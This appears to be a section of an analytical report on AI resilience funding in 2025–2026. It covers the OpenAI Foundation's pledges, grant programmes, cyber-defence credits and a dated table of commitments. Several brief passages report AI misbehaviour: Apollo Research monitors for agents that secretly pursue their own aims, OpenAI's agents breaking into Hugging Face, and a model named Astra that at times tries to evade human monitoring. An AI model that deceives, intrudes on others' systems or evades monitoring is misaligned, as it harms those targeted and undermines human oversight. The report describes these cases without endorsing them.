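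The foundation made its $25 billion pledge in the same month as the restructuring. The sum was almost 1,800 times what it had on hand in January, but about 15 per cent of what its holdings were worth in December. Most of that wealth was still in OpenAI shares, so how easily the foundation can pay depends partly on how OpenAI does and whether the foundation can sell its shares.

The pledge covers two causes, and the foundation has not said in its main announcements how it will divide the money between them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted in December that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. Six months later, the foundation promised the money only for "the years ahead".

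### The AI Resilience programme

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, chair of the foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of this counts towards the $25 billion, so adding the two pledges would count that money twice.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the AI Resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (1 June 2026), he described four areas of work and said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He defined AI resilience as the "ecosystem approach" society needs to reduce AI's risks and get the most from its benefits, which is much broader than the ability to withstand and recover from shocks.

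The biosecurity plans fit the narrower definition best. Zaremba wants defences that work against many pathogens, including new ones. These include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, early outbreak detection and medical treatments. The programme will also try to make dangerous biological materials harder to obtain, which is prevention. In cybersecurity, it will focus on organisations that cannot afford good defences.

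The third area, AI model safety, is mostly prevention. It includes alignment research and independent evaluation of models, much of which would fit in the development and risk assessment chapters of the Singapore Consensus. The remaining area, AI's effects on young people, starts with research on where AI helps or harms children's development. The results could help schools and families adapt, but they could also lead companies to design safer products.

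The foundation has not said how it divided the $130 million. If each area received a quarter, biosecurity and cybersecurity would together get $65 million, more than ten times what the UK's systemic safety programme awarded.

A broader definition would raise the total from $130 million to $380 million, almost six times the $65 million in the narrow example. The difference is $250 million that the foundation announced in May 2026 for workers and economies affected by AI, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, a Russian report based on Reuters. The money is for studying the labour market, helping people who are already losing jobs, and finding fairer ways to share AI's economic benefits. The foundation runs this as a separate programme, but Zaremba considers it part of the wider resilience agenda, and the *International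 AI Safety Report 2026* also treats job losses as a shock that society must absorb.

### How much the foundation has paid

In a June essay, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was working to finalise the $130 million in grants and would share them publicly soon, although Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reported that the foundation had launched them. In late September, the foundation's home page still linked to his essay as the latest news on AI resilience.

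By then the foundation had announced more grants for its other main cause. Zaremba mentions a first $100 million for life sciences in April, in a programme that focused first on Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some datasets would benefit many people but no single institution has enough reason to pay for them, an argument also made in debates about resilience. The money, however, is for medical research, not for helping society cope with AI.

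The foundation's total giving grew quickly. It awarded about $41 million in 2025. In December 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on its finances, said the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The report gives no separate figure for resilience.

The foundation has pledged $25 billion for two causes, approved $1 billion across all its programmes and paid out less than that, so it would be misleading to say it is spending $25 billion on resilience. It approved the $1 billion in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, it would need almost 17 years to award the full $25 billion, even if every dollar counted towards the pledge. It could speed up, since it was still hiring staff and setting up programmes in 2026.

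### Community grants and smaller awards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted $50 million from OpenAI as investment in resilience. The money went to community organisations. OpenAI promised it in July 2025, after an advisory commission recommended ways for the non-profit to pursue its mission. In December the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000 each. The remaining $9.5 million followed in 2026 and included grants for health, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

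The foundation then committed another $50 million. On 1 October 2026, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 recipients in community services, the arts and local journalism. They can choose whether to use AI and which products to use.

Most of this money supports useful local work that is only loosely related to resilience. A newspaper with more reporters could help residents check a false claim that criminals have poisoned the water supply, but a museum that uses AI to catalogue its collection would be no better prepared for an attack. The grants are unrestricted, so a charity could also spend the money on secure backups. Without reports on what the recipients did, outsiders can't tell how much of the $100 million made communities more resilient.

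In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a separate $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI. It is easy to confuse with these funds, but it is mainly about adopting AI. Better public health services could still help a city in an emergency.

Like much of OpenAI's community funding, Anthropic's $10 million for research on AI's economic effects could help resilience only indirectly.

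The AI Safety Fund, which supports research on the most advanced AI, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for proposals that covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Not all of that money counts as resilience funding. One project, at the California Institute of Technology, is defensive technology that aims to detect biological threats that imitate proteins. But Apollo Research is building monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, which belongs under control or prevention.

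Founders Pledge recorded a grant of $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that coordinates roughly 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity, partly so that they can respond together when something happens. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommended similar coordination. But the organisations would need working relationships with hospitals and emergency services to help much in an outbreak.

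Companies can also invest in defensive technology instead of donating to it. In late 2025, OpenAI led a funding round for Red Queen Bio, a start-up that designs antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens. The round raised $15 million from all investors combined, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. Investors expect a share of any profit, so this money should be counted separately from grants, though a successful drug would be just as useful in an outbreak however it was funded.

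### Credits for defenders

OpenAI's largest programme for cyber defenders mostly provides the company's own products. In April 2026, OpenAI offered security teams access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and $10 million in credits for using its models, according to codepipelines' *OpenAI Expands Cyber Defense Grants* (2026). On 3 September, it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access to AI security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Water utilities, power grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits in the United States would come first, with other countries to follow.

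A billion dollars of subsidised access can be worth more or less than a billion dollars in cash. Suppose OpenAI gives a water utility access that normally sells for $100,000. OpenAI could reasonably announce it as a $100,000 contribution, even though providing it might cost only $40,000 and the utility might have paid no more than $25,000 for it. If the utility never uses the tools, OpenAI gives up almost nothing. But if they stop an attack that would have cut off a town's water, the benefit could be far greater than $100,000.

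A utility also cannot use credits to hire a technician or replace an old control system. If an AI tool finds 50 flaws in an afternoon and the utility's only technician can install two patches a week, fixing them all will take almost six months. The training and support in Daybreak may help, but much depends on how much of the $1 billion OpenAI allocates to them rather than to access to its tools.

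For some purposes, access to AI models may be more useful than funding, because money cannot buy a tool that its developer restricts. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading ones, so a programme that spends its first year approving applications would miss much of the advantage of early access.

The same products also have a commercial market. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6 Cyber to Amazon's Bedrock service with up to $25 million in credits, and that JPMorgan Chase was using OpenAI's cyber models to find software weaknesses. Subsidies matter more for a small water company than for a large bank that can pay for this itself, but they may also make the water company a paying customer later.

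### The money and the documents in date order

The table lists the main commitments alongside the priority documents. It does not cover all funding. For example, it leaves out Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund because the estimates of their giving described earlier do not separate resilience from prevention. "In kind" means products or services instead of cash.

| Date | Funder or document | Amount | Purpose or content | Status |
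|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | AI literacy and records of where content came from | Pledge, with awards |
| January 2025 | **First full International AI Safety Report** | – | No section on resilience | – |
| March 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £5 million | AI security, including disruption to healthcare and energy | Pledge |
| April 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | 20 projects | Award |
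| May 2025 | **First Singapore Consensus** | – | One paragraph on resilience | – |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $50 million | Community organisations | Pledge; awards followed from December |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledge |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI and other investors | $15 million | Antibody drugs | Investment |
| By February 2026 | Anthropic | $10 million | Research on AI's economic effects | Pledge |
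| February 2026 | **Second International AI Safety Report** | – | Full section on resilience | – |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million | Alignment research, shown for contrast | Pledge |
| March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | All programmes | Pledge, partly within the $25 billion |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | $10 million | Credits for security teams | Pledge, in kind |
| May 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | Pledge |
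| June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Awards being finalised |
| July 2026 | **Second Singapore Consensus** | – | Chapter on resilience | – |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Security tools, training and support | Pledge, in kind |
| October 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | 163 community organisations | Award |
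| By December 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | All programmes | Award; several hundred million dollars paid |

Adding up the amounts would give a meaningless total. The $1 billion from March overlaps with the $25 billion, the awards listed for December probably include several from earlier rows, and Daybreak's $1 billion is mostly or entirely in kind.

OpenAI's $7.5 million for alignment research, which is prevention, also shows how loosely the company uses the word "resilience". When it announced the money for the UK institute's Alignment Project, OpenAI listed "AI resilience" among the things it considers essential and called the grant a step towards them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

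### Did the funding come after the documents?

The $25 billion pledge came before both 2026 documents, so neither can have caused it. The International AI Safety Report can't have prompted Microsoft and OpenAI's fund either, because they created it in early May 2024 and the report's first edition, an interim one, came out later that month.

The two 2025 documents probably did not inspire the pledge. They came before it, but both covered resilience only briefly and said much more about alignment and risk assessment. OpenAI had also put its name to a "Societal Resilience Fund" a year before the Singapore paragraph appeared, so it did not get the term from that document.

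The pledge may instead have influenced the documents, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited it as an example of recent investment in resilience.

The February report could have influenced the grants and programmes announced from March 2026, and their contents are a partial test of whether it did. Cyberattacks were among the main threats to which the report applied resilience, but a few weeks later Taylor's list of initial areas for the AI Resilience programme included only young people, biosecurity and model safety. Zaremba had added cybersecurity by June.

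In April, between Taylor's update and Zaremba's essay, OpenAI gave security teams access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The company was dealing directly that spring with models that could help both attackers and defenders, which was probably a stronger reason to add cybersecurity than the February report, though the report may have taken a few months to have an effect.

None of the report's leading examples closely resembles the foundation's work on young people. Taylor's plans for model safety do resemble the results of the 2025 expert survey, where methods for testing models ranked highly. But OpenAI and other AI companies had tested their models for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the survey influenced him.

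### The reasons funders gave

When funders explained their decisions, they gave reasons other than the research-priority documents. Microsoft (2024) said the Societal Resilience Fund followed from voluntary commitments to the White House and an agreement among technology companies on deceptive AI in elections. OpenAI presented its $50 million as a response to its own advisory commission. Taylor wrote that the AI Resilience programme would begin where concerns about AI's effects were already apparent and early work could make a real difference.

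Zaremba gave the fullest explanation. He compared AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added fire services, building codes, insulated wires and independent testing. He said OpenAI's early team had believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, but the foundation now regarded that as only one part of the problem. In an interview for *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), he said he was using a memoir of the campaign to eradicate smallpox as a guidebook for the programme.

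Neither Taylor's update nor Zaremba's essay mentions the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus or an expert survey. None of the reasons above is that such a document changed a funder's plans.

Zaremba made an argument about neglect without using the word. He observed that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, and said the foundation would concentrate on important organisations with fewer resources. His claim about who is short of money is more useful to a funder than a comparison with total investment in AI. But he gave no figures for what these organisations spend or need, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the gap.

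The idea may have reached Zaremba through philanthropy. In the essay he thanks Jacob Trefethen, who heads the foundation's life sciences programme and came from Coefficient Giving, which considers neglectedness when it chooses causes. Zaremba could also have reached the idea on his own, for example by comparing a bank's computer security with a small town's.

### Restructuring, incidents and commercial interest

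The restructuring best explains how much money was available, since a foundation with $14 million could not have promised $25 billion, however strong the evidence for a cause. It does not explain why the foundation chose to fund AI resilience when it could have put everything into medical research, education or alignment. That choice fits OpenAI's existing use of the term, its stated mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and the pressure on an AI company to deal with risks that its products may increase.

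New cyber capabilities and the incidents of 2026 better explain Daybreak. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company faced more scrutiny afterwards. In late August, OpenAI joined more than 100 companies in warning that little time was left to strengthen defences. It announced Daybreak on the same day as Astra, its most capable model yet, which could at times try to evade human monitoring. OpenAI's stated reason for Daybreak was that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months.

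Commercial interest could have led to the same decision. According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. A company preparing to do so has reason to show investors and regulators that it takes the risks seriously. Subsidised access also introduces new organisations to OpenAI's products. The announcement came while the company was under scrutiny for an attack by its own agents.

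Some people in the non-profit sector worry about the foundation's accountability and its independence from the company, the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported. Others see the donations as a distraction, according to *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, because the foundation also has the final say over the company's safety and security decisions. If the foundation gives $100 million to biosecurity but lets the company release a model that makes biological attacks much easier, the grants might not make up for the added risk.

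A patched water system is safer whether OpenAI paid for the work out of concern, self-interest or both, but its motives could affect which defences get money. A company selling AI tools has more reason to subsidise automated patching than paper records, even where paper records would do more to keep a hospital running. The foundation is better placed to correct this bias because it can give cash for things the company does not sell.

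### Influence without a citation

A funder can act on a document without naming it. Staff from OpenAI attended the 2025 Singapore conference, and AI companies commented on the 2026 report before it came out. Someone at the foundation may have read a draft, discussed it with colleagues and later supported a grant for DNA screening, and outsiders would see only the grant.

The documents and the funding may also have appeared close together because they shared a cause. As AI models improved at hacking and biology, researchers had more reason to write about resilience and funders had more reason to pay for it. Both could have responded to the same tests and incidents without influencing each other. This explanation fits the record of 2026 better than the idea that the documents produced the funding, but it doesn't rule out that they influenced some grants.

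The documents' influence on researchers is easier to see. Simons and colleagues, for example, open their study of company contributions by citing the new section in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and give its discussion of loss of control and wider security threats as part of their reason for studying AI agents. Studies like theirs could eventually influence funders by showing them what to measure, but that takes longer than the few months between the February report and the grants Zaremba described in June.

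Even if every dollar the OpenAI Foundation had approved by December 2026 counted towards its pledge, about $24 billion remained unassigned and open to influence. The foundation could use some of it to test which resilience measures work, which the February report identified as a major gap. It could also put more into model safety, which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board in September, knows particularly well.
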